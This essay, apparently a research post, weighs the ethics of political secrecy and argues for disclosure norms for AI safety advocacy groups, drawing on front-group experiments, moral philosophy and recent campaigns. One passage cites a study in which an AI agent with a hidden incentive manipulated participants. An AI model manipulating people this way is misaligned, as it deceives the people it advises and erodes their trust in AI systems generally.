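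Dowling and colleagues also mention that groups with undisclosed donors backed the winner or attacked the loser in 63% of the state races they entered in 2014, compared with about half for independent groups overall. This is at most weak evidence that concealment helped, because these groups may have picked easier races.

The closest experimental match to an exposed front group is older. Pfau, Haigh and colleagues (2007), in *The Influence of Corporate Front-Group Stealth Campaigns*, followed 204 American students through four weekly sessions. All of them began by favouring government action on wetlands, drug prices or litter. In the third week, each read a press release from a real group with a reassuring name that opposed such action. One was Citizens for Better Medicare, which fought federal controls on drug prices. In the fourth week they read a news-style story that exposed the group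 and named a corporate sponsor, in that case the drug company Merck. The students gave ratings from 1 to 7:

| Average rating | At the start | After the group's message | After exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support for government action | 5.57 | 5.31 | 5.52 |
| Credibility of the front group | 4.78 | 5.15 | 4.18 |
| Credibility of its corporate sponsor | 5.15 | 5.26 | 4.63 |

The front groups' messages slightly weakened support for regulation and improved the groups' own image. Opinions of the sponsors, who were still unnamed, did not change. Exposure wiped out most of the persuasion, but it did not make people more supportive of regulation than they had been at the start. It also left both the groups and their sponsors with less credibility than they had started with, so the sponsors' reputations suffered more than their cause did.

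The participants in the experiment were students, who are easier to sway than most voters, and they answered straight after reading, so nobody knows how long the damage lasted. No comparison group saw the same message with the company's name on it from the start. Some of the fall in credibility may therefore have come from learning what the company wanted, and the company would have lost that credibility even if it had been open.

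More than half of the students had also read a general warning about front groups in the second week. Those students held on to their original views better than the others, with average support of 5.45 after the group's message, compared with 5.13. A public that has heard about several front groups may be harder for the next one to persuade.

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that chatbots, too, were less persuasive when they disclosed that they were trying to persuade. Participants agreed more strongly that organisations using this approach should be publicly accountable (4.37 on average) than that such organisations were untrustworthy (3.07) or harmed their own causes (3.09).

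There is less evidence on how exposure affects allied groups, but it suggests that the damage spreads to them. Walker and Le (2022) argue in *Poisoning the Well* that astroturfing harms trust in advocacy organisations, which people normally expect to speak for the members they claim to represent. In an experiment with written scenarios, Lock and Seele found that people had very little trust in an organisation that faked a grassroots movement, and even less if they thought the practice was common. Each new scandal could therefore make the next one more damaging.

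*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) found a comparable effect with AI. Participants took advice from an AI agent that had a hidden incentive to manipulate them, and some used an interface that pointed out its tactics. By the end, when everyone had learned about the incentive, trust in AI in general had fallen in both groups, even though participants had met only one dishonest agent. None of these studies measured how much trust a political movement would lose in this way, or how long it would take to regain it.

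## Is political secrecy wrong when the cause is good?

People who hide their part in a political campaign usually believe in its cause. Santamaria thought he was defending the Church, and people who expect AI to kill everybody have a better cause than his if they are right. Such people can use the break-even calculation to estimate whether concealment is likely to help their cause, but they can't use it to decide whether they have a right to conceal their role.

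### Kant's test and Rawls's version

In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Immanuel Kant proposed that actions affecting other people's rights are wrong "if their maxim is incompatible with publicity" (a maxim is the principle on which a person acts). One of his examples is a large state that wants to absorb a small neighbour whose land divides its territory. If the large state announced this principle, other small states would unite against it and the plan would fail, and Kant took this need for secrecy as a sign that the plan was unjust.

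Militant acted on roughly the principle that a Trotskyist organisation may work inside Labour as long as it denies that it exists. Militant could not have announced this principle and carried on, so the principle fails Kant's publicity test.

Passing Kant's publicity test proves much less than failing it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005), Kant's reasoning implies that the stronger a despot is, the more of his principles he can safely announce. A rich company can likewise announce that it will spend $100 million against its critics and then do so. Kant also used the test to condemn every rebellion, because a people who openly reserved the right to revolt would not really have a ruler. Yet most people today think some tyrants deserved to be overthrown by conspirators who kept their plans secret. The test therefore seems to unfairly favor the strong over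 the weak.

The American philosopher John Rawls applied the idea to shared rules in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), asking which principles people would choose if everyone were going to know them and know that others accepted them too. In *Publicity in morality*, Hooker (2010) explains the publicity requirement as requiring that moral rules be fit to be "widely known and explicitly recognized", to be taught, and to justify people's behaviour to others. A rule that allowed sincere groups to deceive the parties they join would do badly by this standard, because once everyone knew of it, no party could take a new member's word, and honest newcomers would suffer.

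### The surprise inspection

Health inspectors have to keep the date of each visit secret, because restaurants that knew it could clean up just beforehand. Hardly anyone thinks this secrecy is unjust. The policy of making surprise inspections can be public, however. Restaurant owners know about it before they open, and they can lobby against it or complain if inspectors abuse it.

This suggests a second-order test of whether people could openly defend the policy of keeping a certain kind of secret, even if they cannot reveal the secret itself. The philosopher David Luban discusses the problem in *The Publicity Principle* (1996). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, drawing on Luban, explains that the more specifically one states the principle, the more likely publicity is to defeat it.

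That allows the inspector's secrecy, but it also lets anyone else justify theirs by stating a vaguer principle. A hidden faction could restate its principle as "use whatever means a just society requires" and announce it openly. Luban imagines courts whose true goal is peace, but which keep the peace best if people believe their goal is justice. The courts could not announce this, but they might still be able to announce a vaguer principle, that officials may mislead people about which of two legitimate goals they are pursuing.

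Luban's suggested remedy is to ask why publicity would defeat the plan. The need for secrecy counts against the plan only if the people who would frustrate it have at least partly good moral grounds for doing so. A restaurant that would clean up for one day if warned of an inspection has no right to conceal its rats, so the need to keep the inspection secret does not count against it. Labour members have every right to decide whom to associate with, so a rival organisation's need to hide its entry from them does count against its plan.

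This makes the test more useful but less neutral, because someone must first decide which objections are legitimate. The Movement could have dismissed Protestant unionists' objections as prejudice, but not the objections of Labor members who did not want an outside body choosing their parliamentary candidates.

It also matters whether the people affected have agreed to the kind of secrecy used. *Deep Secrecy* (Pozen, 2010), a study of government secrets, argues that officials can have a democratic mandate for secrecy if the public has authorised it and can review its use afterwards. A union can vote to hold secret ballots, and a party can allow private caucuses. None of the hosts in the historical cases had agreed to let organised groups deny their own existence.

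### Sidgwick and the enlightened few

The English philosopher Henry Sidgwick took nearly the opposite view from Kant. As a utilitarian, he judged acts by how much happiness they produce. In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), he argued that it may be right to do, and recommend in private, "what it would not be right to advocate openly".

Sidgwick reasoned that some acts do good only while they are rare. He compared celibacy with lying, since he thought either would be disastrous if everyone practised it. Society could safely and openly permit celibacy, because most people would still want to marry. But if everyone learned that lying was sometimes acceptable, their reluctance to lie would fade. An occasional lie could therefore be right even though publicly defending lying was wrong. Sidgwick concluded that this doctrine, which philosophers call esoteric morality, should itself be kept fairly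 secret.

Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer defend Henry Sidgwick in *Secrecy in consequentialism* (2010), where they test his claims on invented cases. In one, a general secretly spares a deserter who has two small children. If soldiers learned that fathers could desert without punishment, the army would fight less well, but nobody finds out and the children keep their father. In a much harder case, a surgeon could secretly kill one patient and use the organs to save four others. De Lazari-Radek and Singer accept that the killing would be right if the secrecy were perfect. They would still teach real doctors never to consider it, because doctors cannot be sure of secrecy or of their own judgement.

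They also object that Rawls's requirement settles the matter by definition. Whether an act can be right only if it stays secret is a moral question, and defining morality to exclude such acts doesn't answer it. This objection seems fair, so critics need to show what is wrong with secrecy.

The philosopher Bernard Williams called Sidgwick's position "Government House utilitarianism", after the residences of colonial governors. De Lazari-Radek and Singer illustrate the objection with white administrators who debate how best to rule the local people without ever consulting them. Such men easily persuade themselves that whatever suits the empire is best for everyone.

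De Lazari-Radek and Singer accept this as a practical danger and add other reasons to avoid secrecy. Shared public rules help people trust one another, elites come to think themselves superior, and people who are misled about the reasons for a rule never learn to judge those reasons. Most people also don't want those in authority to deceive them. De Lazari-Radek and Singer therefore think that consequentialists, who judge acts only by their results, should be open in most cases.

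Their concessions do not fully answer Williams, because something would be wrong even if the governor never made a mistake. *What's wrong with esoteric morality* (Cholbi, 2020) offers one explanation. People know what benefits and burdens them largely from their own point of view, so a theory that some of them ought not to believe cannot justify to them the burdens it imposes. The students who ran the National Student Association without knowing about the CIA's money bore a risk to their reputations that nobody had asked them to accept.

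### What hidden influence takes from a host

The democratic argument against covert influence, which does not depend on Kant, is that concealment takes away people's choices about how to respond. People who know who is trying to influence them can refuse to cooperate, argue back or give the message less weight. The two groups that left OpenAI's child-safety coalition could have refused to join if the invitation had named the company.

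Pozen distinguishes shallow secrets from deep ones, using terms that the sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele introduced in 1988. If an employee knows that her boss held a closed meeting about her work, the secret is shallow, and she can demand to hear what happened. If she doesn't know the meeting took place, the secret is deep, and she cannot ask about it. Deep secrecy also hurts the people who keep the secret, because outsiders cannot correct a plan they have never heard of.

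By this measure, Public First Action's donors are a fairly shallow secret, because anyone can see that the group will not name them and can hold that against it. OpenAI's role in the coalition was a deep secret from the members who had no reason to suspect it.

Pozen writes about governments, which can tax and imprison people and so owe them more explanation than a campaign group does. But Bruno (2017) argues in *Democracy Beyond Disclosure* that private actors also have duties of transparency, though these duties are limited and leave room for concealment in deliberation and dissent.

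Concealed coordination can mislead people even when every statement is true. Suppose a senator thinks a bill is as likely to be good as bad, and that an expert is twice as likely to endorse a good bill as a bad one. Each independent endorsement doubles the odds that the bill is good, so five letters of endorsement raise them to 32 to 1, or about 97%. But if one office wrote all five letters and the experts signed because they trusted that office, the letters are only about as much evidence as one endorsement, and the odds are 2 to 1, or about 67%. The senator would be too confident because he overestimated how many people had judged the bill for themselves, even though the experts may have believed everything they signed.

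Real cases usually fall in between, because experts who sign a letter have often read and thought about it. The evidence can also be weaker than a single letter, for instance if the office approached fifty experts and passed along only the five who agreed.

A defender of secrecy could reply that people should judge an argument on its merits, and knowing who made it only prejudices them. Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay, for example, published *The Federalist Papers* in 1787 and 1788 under the name Publius. Readers could see that Publius was a pseudonym and allow for that, and because the three men wrote as one author, their side looked smaller than it was. By contrast, a front group uses a false name to look independent, and a hidden faction makes its members' shared opinion look like the separate opinions of many people.

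### Persecution

Secrecy is easiest to justify when disclosure would endanger members. In 1956 Alabama sued to stop the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP), the country's leading black civil rights organisation, from operating in the state. A court ordered the NAACP to hand over the names and addresses of all its Alabama members. It refused, and the court fined it $100,000 for contempt.

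In *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958), the US Supreme Court unanimously held that Alabama could not force the NAACP to reveal its membership list. The NAACP had shown that members whose names became public had faced "economic reprisal, loss of employment, threat of physical coercion" and other hostility. The court found that disclosure would probably deter people from joining, and that Alabama had not shown a good enough reason to require it.

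The NAACP kept very little secret. It operated under its own name, stated its aims, and gave Alabama the names of its officers and directors and the number of its members in the state. The judgment therefore supports hiding the names of ordinary members who face reprisals, but offers much less support to a group that hides its existence, its leaders or its purpose. A 1928 decision had upheld a New York law requiring the Ku Klux Klan to file its membership list, but the court distinguished that case, partly because of the Klan's record of violence and intimidation.

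The secret ballot rests on a similar argument. John Stuart Mill wanted open voting because he thought voters held a public trust, but he accepted secrecy where powerful people could coerce them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that it may be wise to protect secrecy before coercion becomes serious, because it may be too late to restore secrecy afterwards. An AI safety group could reasonably keep its members' names private on these grounds, even if nobody is threatening them yet.

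The excuse for secrecy is weaker when someone wants public office and fears only that disclosing their allegiance would hurt their chances. That fear is not trivial, since the court included job loss in its list of reprisals. But officials choosing an adviser have a legitimate interest in knowing the adviser's commitments, while Alabama had no such interest in knowing the names of NAACP members.

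### Opponents who also hide

Each side in the AI dispute could say that it would be foolish to disclose if the other side did not. The Movement defended its secrecy against communists with a similar argument. A group does not have to tell its opponents its plans, just as a football team does not have to announce its tactics.

Covert influence usually deceives third parties as well as opponents. If two lobbies hide their funders from a legislator, the legislator has two misleading sources instead of one. An opponent's secrecy is a good reason to expose the opponent or to demand a rule that binds both sides. At most, it excuses secrecy in return about information that would help only the opponent.

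This excuse is also easy to abuse, because a group can seldom be sure what its opponents are hiding. If suspicion is enough to justify secrecy, each side can defend its own by pointing to the other's.

### Stakes as high as extinction

Even some defenders of publicity make an exception for disasters. Hooker, who rejects esoteric morality, thinks that people may break ordinary moral rules when nothing else would prevent a catastrophe. De Lazari-Radek and Singer reply that this exception permits the secrecy he rejects, because sometimes only deception will prevent the catastrophe. Extinction would clearly count as one.

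They also hold that anyone who practises esoteric morality must be willing for others to do the same in relevantly similar circumstances. This is a serious problem for political groups, because groups with opposing aims can each believe that the stakes are high. Militant believed it was working to end capitalism, and the Movement believed it was saving Australia from communism. If high stakes permit concealment, they also permit it for Marc Andreessen, a major donor to Leading the Future, who wrote in 2023 that any slowing of AI would lead to deaths, and that deaths AI could have prevented were "a form of murder".

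An AI safety group might answer that groups should conceal their campaigns only when they are right about the stakes, but in practice every sufficiently convinced group will follow that rule, because people can act only on what they believe. Suppose that ten such groups run hidden campaigns and only one is right. Its campaign may do a great deal of good, but the other nine are also acting on what they take to be enormous stakes, and one of them may bring about the disaster that the first is trying to prevent.

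High stakes also make criticism more valuable. A group that is wrong about how to prevent extinction needs people to point out the mistake, and keeping its plans a deep secret excludes most of those who could. High stakes do not show that concealment works better than openness, either. Multiplying every gain and loss in the break-even calculation by a thousand does not change the acceptable risk of exposure.

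None of this rules out lying to stop someone from setting off a bomb. The danger there is immediate and fairly certain, the deception is brief, and almost anyone would approve of it afterwards. A political campaign, however, lasts for years, and its opponents dispute its premises.

### Too little time

Some people think that powerful AI will arrive before they can persuade the public. Pozen sees some merit in the general argument for secrecy, and gives the example of health officials who discover a new virus. They might say nothing until they know how dangerous it is, to avoid panic. But Pozen objects that the officials are experts on disease, not on how to weigh public health against everything else people care about, and that by keeping quiet they make that decision for everyone.

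A shortage of time can justify at most a short delay in telling the public. Officials who plan to announce the virus on Friday have a better case than officials with no plan to announce it. A shortage of time could hardly justify Militant's 27 years of secrecy. Haste can also backfire in politics, because a law that passes before people understand the reasons for it will have few defenders when opponents try to repeal it.

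### What both sides condemn

Kant and his successors object to deception in principle, while de Lazari-Radek and Singer object to it in most cases because of its effects. On either view, a political group acts wrongly if it denies its existence to its host, recruits members under a false account of who runs it, or presents a coordinated campaign as independent opinion. Consequentialists can best defend secrecy when nobody will ever find out, but a group with many members, bank accounts and rivals cannot count on that.

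Both also permit a lot of secrecy. Surprise inspections and secret ballots are easy to defend in public, and so is secrecy that protects members from violence. A private draft is usually harmless, although it becomes harder to defend once it goes to the people who will write the law.

Lawful donor secrecy is more disputed. Congress openly chose to let some nonprofits withhold their donors' names, and some donors have good reason to fear reprisals. But voters cannot take a donor's interests into account without knowing who the donor is, and rich donors rarely face the dangers that the NAACP's members did.

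People also disagree about hidden motives. Kogelmann (2021), in *Secret Government*, describes one understanding of publicity that forbids officials to present utilitarian recommendations in the language of another moral theory. Under a similar standard, an adviser who fears human extinction could not argue for limits on chip exports by talking only about China. That seems too strict if the adviser also believes the argument about China, since people expect advocates to choose reasons that matter to their listeners. But arguing this way is ordinary deception if the adviser thinks the argument is false or denies fearing extinction when asked.

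## What AI safety groups should disclose

AI safety advocates were arguing among themselves about secrecy well before the Trump administration attacked them. Much of the argument dates from late 2023, when *Politico* had just reported on the Horizon fellows and some advocates had begun to talk publicly about extinction. Most agreed that AI might kill everyone but disagreed about whether it would help to say so, or to disclose who their friends and funders were.

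### Power and suspicion

Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI, argued in *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* (2024) that the AI safety community arouses suspicion because of what it does, whatever its motives. He called the community "structurally power-seeking", meaning that it tends to act in ways that greatly increase its power. It raises a lot of money, seeks influence in governments and companies, prefers to hire and fund people who share its worries, and recruits students. Ngo did not think its members were selfish, but outsiders cannot check that, and people who want power for its own sake would do many of the same things.

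Ngo expected the world to resist, and gave hostile journalism and criticism of billionaire donors as early examples. He proposed that advocates pay more attention to legitimacy, by informing the public and designing safeguards that stop anyone from gaining too much power over AI. He also proposed that they care less about whether decision-makers already fear AI and more about whether those decision-makers are competent. He later added that people who think it is their job to *ensure* a good outcome will try to control everyone who might spoil it. When that backfires, they become more worried and try to take more control.

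Some readers were not convinced. One wanted a more rigorous comparison with movements such as climate activism. Another thought advocates should also get better at winning power struggles, but admitted that this would be uncooperative. A later reviewer gave the post no credit, arguing that American politics polarises almost any issue that becomes prominent. On this view, advocates face a trade-off between public attention and support from both parties, however well they behave.

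The 2026 attacks mostly support the reviewer's view, since critics relied on facts that effective altruists had published. Most of the activities on Ngo's list are also public. Disclosure shows outsiders who is gaining power but doesn't persuade them that those people should have it.

In *Do not conquer what you cannot defend*, Oliver Habryka (2026), who runs the forum LessWrong, tells of a wise king whose neighbours gladly join his kingdom, until a rival poisons him and inherits all of it. Habryka suspects that AI safety and effective altruism have likewise built something large that they cannot protect from corruption. Many small, uncoordinated efforts might have achieved less, but they would not all have failed together. He estimates that more than half of AI safety talent works at the leading AI companies, and thinks the field's view of how hard alignment is has come to depend on those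 companies' incentives.

A commenter objected that divided groups are easier to capture, as the Spanish conquerors of the Americas showed by playing local peoples against each other. Habryka partly agreed. He thought the worst arrangement was a loose movement that follows whoever currently has the most prestige, and said he would feel better if AI safety had formal membership and something like courts. Formal membership would also let outsiders show that they do not belong, which the Turkish teachers accused of Gülenism had no way to do. However, a hostile government could misuse the membership list.

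### Is leaving something out a lie?

Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour (2023), then at the AI company Conjecture, accused much of the field of dishonesty. In their view, many advocates privately wanted AI progress to stop but asked officials only for what seemed feasible, because voicing an extreme view would hurt their credibility. Leahy and Alfour called this lying if it predictably led people to believe something false, even when every sentence was true. They also thought it was bad strategy, because the field could not jointly call for a halt while its members hid that they wanted one.

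The replies to *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* exposed a weakness in its accusation, which was that some of the people it criticised may never have believed that a halt was the best policy. One commenter thought that good safety standards, enforced by a regulator, could bring the risk below 5%. Another believed that AI posed a catastrophic risk but that a general pause would be bad policy. This commenter drew a comparison with climate change, arguing that scientists helped by saying that warming was dangerous, but that pressure on them to endorse shrinking the economy did harm.

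A third commenter, who had interviewed policy staff while evaluating a grant, described advocates who talked to officials about AI-designed bioweapons even though they worried more about AI taking over. He did not call this a lie, because they believed in both dangers and politicians do not expect advisers to volunteer every opinion. Giving a falsely low estimate of the takeover risk when asked would be a lie.

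Alfour's follow-up, *On Lies and Liars*, rejects that distinction. It defines a lie as anything, including an omission, that predictably makes people more wrong about the world or about what the speaker thinks. Alfour allows exceptions, such as misleading a murderer about where a friend is, or the public about one's private life. But the definition still seems too broad for a half-hour meeting, where any choice of topics will leave some false impression.

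But omissions that each mislead an official only slightly can together leave the official badly wrong about what experts think. If fifty advisers each decide to mention only bioweapons, the official will reasonably conclude that few experts fear an AI takeover, even if many do.

People also disagree about what counts as an honest answer. At a Senate hearing in 2023, Senator Gary Peters asked Jason Matheny, the head of RAND, what risk artificial general intelligence posed and how likely it was to matter soon. Matheny said "I don't know", called the question really difficult, and recommended audits and closer tracking of computing power. In *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy*, a dialogue with a policy worker in Washington, Habryka called the reply evasive. Matheny may have been sincere, and nobody has shown that he was hiding a firmer view. But Peters could not have told from the reply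 whether Matheny thought the risk was nearer 1% or 30%.

### The case for quiet work

People who work quietly have practical reasons. Habryka's partner in the dialogue had heard second-hand of a congressional office that took someone less seriously after they mentioned extinction. The argument that AI could take over also takes a long time to explain, and a staffer with twenty minutes may want to hear about the bill instead.

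Newcomers can do damage as well. The commenter who had interviewed policy staff imagined enthusiastic amateurs getting meetings in Congress, proposing a licensing system and revealing that they know little about how laws pass. When an established think tank brings a similar plan six months later, the staffers already associate the idea with fools. Loud warnings can also come too early, because officials who stake their reputations on predicting a catastrophe may look silly if ten uneventful years follow.

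These are good reasons to train the people who speak to officials and to let them choose their topics, but much weaker reasons to hide relationships. Habryka said he had often heard that effective altruists in Washington recruited one another into policy posts, asked recruits to play down their connections and punished those who talked. His partner had a milder experience outside Washington, when a few people in AI governance asked for help playing down a friendship. Neither gave names, so it is hard to know how common this was.

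Habryka accepted some secrecy, for example by dissidents or by gay people in a hostile society. But he thought effective altruists had lost their "conspiracy license" when FTX, Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, turned out to be a fraud. He feared a "McCarthy-esque" reaction once the public noticed how many people in government belonged to one close social group. His partner was more forgiving and proposed a compromise in which people could avoid bringing up their ties to effective altruism, but should answer honestly if asked and never ask others to play those ties down. Both were glad *Politico* had published its reports, and his partner wished people had come forward first.

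Anton Leicht's *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* defends expert work on different grounds. Leicht argues that a mass movement needs a simple, lasting demand, while useful AI policies change quickly. A movement formed around a pause at the level of GPT-4, a model from 2023, would have nothing workable to ask for today. Road safety campaigners can count deaths to see whether a new law helps, but nobody can observe a fall in extinction risk. Leicht therefore expects more popular causes, such as jobs or hostility to technology companies, to take over any movement that AI safety starts.

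He also thinks manufactured support would discredit genuine support. In 2025, 99 senators voted to remove a ban on state AI laws from a bill, partly because they believed conservative voters sincerely opposed it. If AI safety funders had organised those voters beforehand, the ban's supporters could have dismissed them as astroturf. Humans First faced a similar accusation a year later.

Leicht would prefer many narrow groups that each speak for a particular constituency, such as artists or workers. His model is Encode, which combines youth advocacy with advocacy for laws against child sexual abuse material. He adds that such groups do less harm to AI safety organisations if people do not identify them mainly with safety. However, a youth group that a safety funder designed to look unconnected is a front group, whereas one that chooses its own cause and names its AI safety donors is an ally.

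### ControlAI's experiment

ControlAI, the British nonprofit that also sponsors YouTube creators, has tried telling lawmakers the most alarming claim first, that AI could cause extinction. Alfour (2026), in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, describes himself as the originator of its plan. He thinks most policymakers have never heard this claim, while think tanks act as if officials had heard it and needed persuading, and so worry too much about seeming respectable. *The current bottleneck is political will* gives him some support, estimating that at least a third of the policymakers its writer had met at international forums lacked even the most basic awareness. It also counts 40 current members of Congress who have publicly discussed artificial general intelligence or loss of control, up from a handful in early 2023.

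ControlAI warns of extinction in the headline of its homepage, *Superintelligent AI*, and calls there for a ban on superintelligence, which it defines as AI more powerful than any person, company or nation. The organisation says it has briefed more than 400 lawmakers in Britain, Canada, Germany and the United States since November 2024. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* reports that 125 British parliamentarians had signed the organisation's statement by 5 May 2026, 93 at Westminster and 32 in the devolved legislatures. The signatures came from just over 160 meetings, nearly all of which ControlAI got by writing to people it did not know.

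The more recent Canadian figures come from *You (yes You) might secretly be really good at xrisk advocacy!* (Ishual, 2026), a 27 November report on a first year of leading the campaign there, largely alone. Ishual had personally briefed more than 135 of Canada's roughly 430 members of parliament and senators, and more than 40 parliamentarians publicly supported the Canadian statement.

In September the British campaign moved from a statement to a proposed law. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* reports that ControlAI drafted a bill to prohibit superintelligence and the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it. More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, signed a letter asking the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back the bill. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that the government refused. Bills from individual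 backbenchers rarely become law without government help.

This is good evidence that a small group can talk openly about extinction and still get meetings, which some advocates had doubted, but weaker evidence that openness changes policy. A backbencher risks little by signing a statement, lawmakers who accept a meeting are probably more sympathetic than those who ignore the email, and most of the figures come from ControlAI. The American results are also less clear. *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026) records more than 90 congressional offices briefed by March but has no comparable list of American supporters.

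Such evidence is hard to interpret, as an earlier disagreement among American advocates shows. *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* describes how its author and a friend who had helped draft a California AI safety bill disagreed about how bluntly to speak, each thinking that events supported their own view. The friend wavered only when a book about the danger received endorsements, which the friend said were "slightly breaking" their model of what was sayable.

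ControlAI's messages have also varied. *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* explains that the campaign first raised awareness and built a coalition, then focused on the case for prohibition as lawmakers came to understand the problem. In July, *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) described a campaign for recognition of the threat. Luciana Berger, the peer leading it, said that success would mean achieving that recognition, along with guardrails and serious investment in British AI. These goals are compatible with prohibition, since a country can invest in ordinary AI and ban superintelligence. But ControlAI's homepage shows all 125 of its British supporters below a call for prohibition, and a lawmaker who signed to recognise a threat has not necessarily agreed to a ban.

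### What the law requires

Disclosure law asks for much less than most people in this debate want. These are the main rules for a group that lobbies in the United States, the European Union or Britain:

| Rule | What it requires | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| US Lobbying Disclosure Act | Groups whose staff lobby above set limits of time and spending report their issues and costs each quarter | Most donors, the names of the officials they met, and campaigns aimed at the public |
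| US Foreign Agents Registration Act | People who do political work at the request or direction of a foreign principal register and label their material | Most foreign grants that come with no request or direction; many agents of private foreign bodies can register as lobbyists instead |
| US nonprofit tax returns | Charities and 501(c)(4) groups publish their finances and larger grants; private foundations also publish their donors | The names of donors to public charities and 501(c)(4) groups |
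| EU Transparency Register | Groups that want to meet senior officials register; those without commercial interests name anyone who gives over €10,000 and over 10% of their budget | Smaller donors, and lobbying of national governments |
| UK register of consultant lobbyists | Firms paid to contact ministers or the most senior civil servants name their clients | An organisation's own staff, and contact with MPs and peers |
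| UK Foreign Influence Registration Scheme | People whom a foreign state directs to influence British politics register | Foreign companies and foundations that act on their own account |

ControlAI's staff could brief every MP in Britain without joining the register of consultant lobbyists. An American foundation could pay for a British campaign without appearing on that register or the foreign influence register, provided no foreign state was involved and the campaign used its own staff. A group that meets only the legal minimum can hide almost everything that damaged the groups in earlier cases.

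### Founders, funders and partners

An AI safety group should say on its own website who founded it, where the founders worked at the time, and who its major funders are. The European threshold of 10% of the budget is a sensible starting point for defining a major funder, and loans and donated staff should count toward it. Disclosure lets readers allow for a funder's interests and leaves less for a hostile reporter to uncover.

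Disclosure will lead some officials to stop listening. Leicht says that senior members of the Trump administration watch where AI safety money goes and readily dismiss advice they can trace to the field's big funders. They may ignore a group that names its donors while still listening to an opponent that hides its own, and donors who want privacy may give to someone else. But the group has no right to be treated as independent by an official who would care about its funding. It can reasonably press for a law that requires its opponents to disclose their donors too.

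The easiest of these norms to defend is telling coalition partners who is funding the coalition before they sign. The invitation needs only a sentence near the top that names the sponsor and its other goals. Putting the name in small print is not enough, as OpenAI's partners in the child-safety coalition found. Some organisations will decline, and campaigners in a hurry may resent the delay. But if a partner would leave on learning the sponsor's name, its membership was never secure, and listing it on the letterhead misleads readers.

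### Fellows and allied groups

A fellowship programme should tell the host office who funds a fellow's salary, instead of naming only itself, and include this in the fellow's public biography. It should also publish how it selects fellows and how much of its budget comes from each major donor. In 2023, Horizon declined to disclose its main funder's share of its budget. If donors give through accounts that hide their names, a programme can ask permission to name them or limit how much anonymous money it accepts.

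The harm from disclosing a donor falls mostly on the fellows, who tend to be young and may not share the donor's views. Opponents could treat a 26-year-old on a one-year stipend as a billionaire's agent. Groups therefore have a strong reason to say so if the money came without instructions, and to disclose only the funding and the selection of fellows, without asking fellows to declare their beliefs. The risk to fellows is a weaker reason to hide the donor, because colleagues who find out later will wonder what else the fellow left out.

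Groups should also disclose when they coordinate, though they cannot list every phone call and need not report sharing an idea at a conference. If one organisation drafted a letter that ten others signed, or one funder paid several groups to campaign for the same bill, lawmakers need to know this to judge how much independent support the proposal has. A line such as "Group A wrote this letter and asked the signatories to join" would be enough, and more informative than the credit for "organizational support" on *Pacing the Frontier*.

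Critics will quote such lines as proof of a conspiracy, as the *Stanford Review* did with that credit. A group that discloses a link may therefore attract more attacks than one that says nothing, but anyone can then check how minor the link is. Groups can also reduce concern about coordination by coordinating less. The commenter who had interviewed policy staff met one person who wanted a new advocacy organisation to keep its message separate from their own organisation's.

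### Beliefs and audiences

People who advise officials about AI should state their real view of the risk when asked. They do not need to invent a precise number. An adviser could say, "I think there is perhaps a one-in-ten chance of a catastrophe, many experts think it is lower, and I would support this bill either way." An employee who cannot speak for their institution can say the view is personal.

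This could reduce their influence and, if the quiet workers are right, hurt colleagues who arrive later with a similar bill. But an official who asks has already raised the subject, so the answer will not seem abrupt. Leahy and Alfour would want advisers to volunteer their fears as well. That seems right when an official has asked an adviser how serious the danger is, or has never heard the adviser's main reason for a policy. It seems too strict when a committee has asked a chip specialist to explain how export licences work.

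Groups should also tell each audience things that are compatible with what they tell the others. Advocates may stress children's safety to parents and military risks to generals if they believe both, but they should not tell one audience that America must win a race to superintelligence and another that nobody should build it. Groups can check for this by imagining each audience reading the messages sent to the others. Parents may find the generals' briefing irrelevant, but if reading it would make them want their names taken off the campaign, the group has misled them.

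Coalitions depend on people who want the same law for different reasons, and a single message for everyone may persuade nobody. Under the check, a group can choose different examples for different audiences as long as it is consistent about what it wants and believes. The check also gives groups a reason to put their briefings online, which makes it harder to tell each side what it wants to hear.

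### What can stay private

AI safety groups can keep drafts private until the drafts reach the staff who write the law. People in most jobs can keep their religion, sexuality, friendships and voting habits private. They can also keep their estimate of extinction risk private until they take a post or give advice that depends on it.

Groups need not name small donors, since someone who gives $50 cannot steer an organisation and may have an employer who would object. People facing threats have the strongest claim to anonymity, as the NAACP's members did, whether they campaign against AI companies or work for them. If a major donor is in danger, an outside accountant could check the group's accounts and confirm publicly that the donor is not an AI company or a foreign government. Readers would learn less than from a name, but they could at least rule out the interests that worry them most.

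### A campaign for people who distrust its funder

Suppose a foundation with well-known ties to effective altruism wants conservative pastors to speak out about the dangers of AI, but many of the pastors distrust the foundation. It plans to contact 1,000 pastors over three years. It expects 100 to join a new group if they do not know who funds the group, but only 50 if they do.

If it hides the link and a reporter finds it, perhaps 70 of the 100 pastors will leave. If the chance of discovery is q, the group can expect to keep 100 − 70q pastors, which is more than 50 as long as q is below about 71%. On these invented numbers, a foundation that cared only about this one campaign would probably hide the link. If exposure also made allied groups lose 100 supporters, the limit would fall to about 29%. A 10% chance of discovery each year adds up to 27% over three years, just under that limit, while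 a 15% chance adds up to 39%, well over it. Critics traced the founders of Humans First within months, so 10% looks too low.

The more basic problem is that the 50 extra pastors would have refused to lend their names if they had known about the link to the sponsor. The plan fails the publicity test because everything it gains by hiding the link depends on those pastors not knowing about it.

If the foundation discloses its link to the group at launch, the group will be smaller but harder to embarrass. The invitation could say that the foundation supplies 80% of the money, that it fears AI could cause human extinction, and that a board of pastors decides what the group says. The board must actually have that power, so it must be able to reject the foundation's favourite bill and keep the grant. Opponents will still call the group astroturf, and some pastors will believe them, but the others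 will have known about the money from the beginning and can say why they joined.

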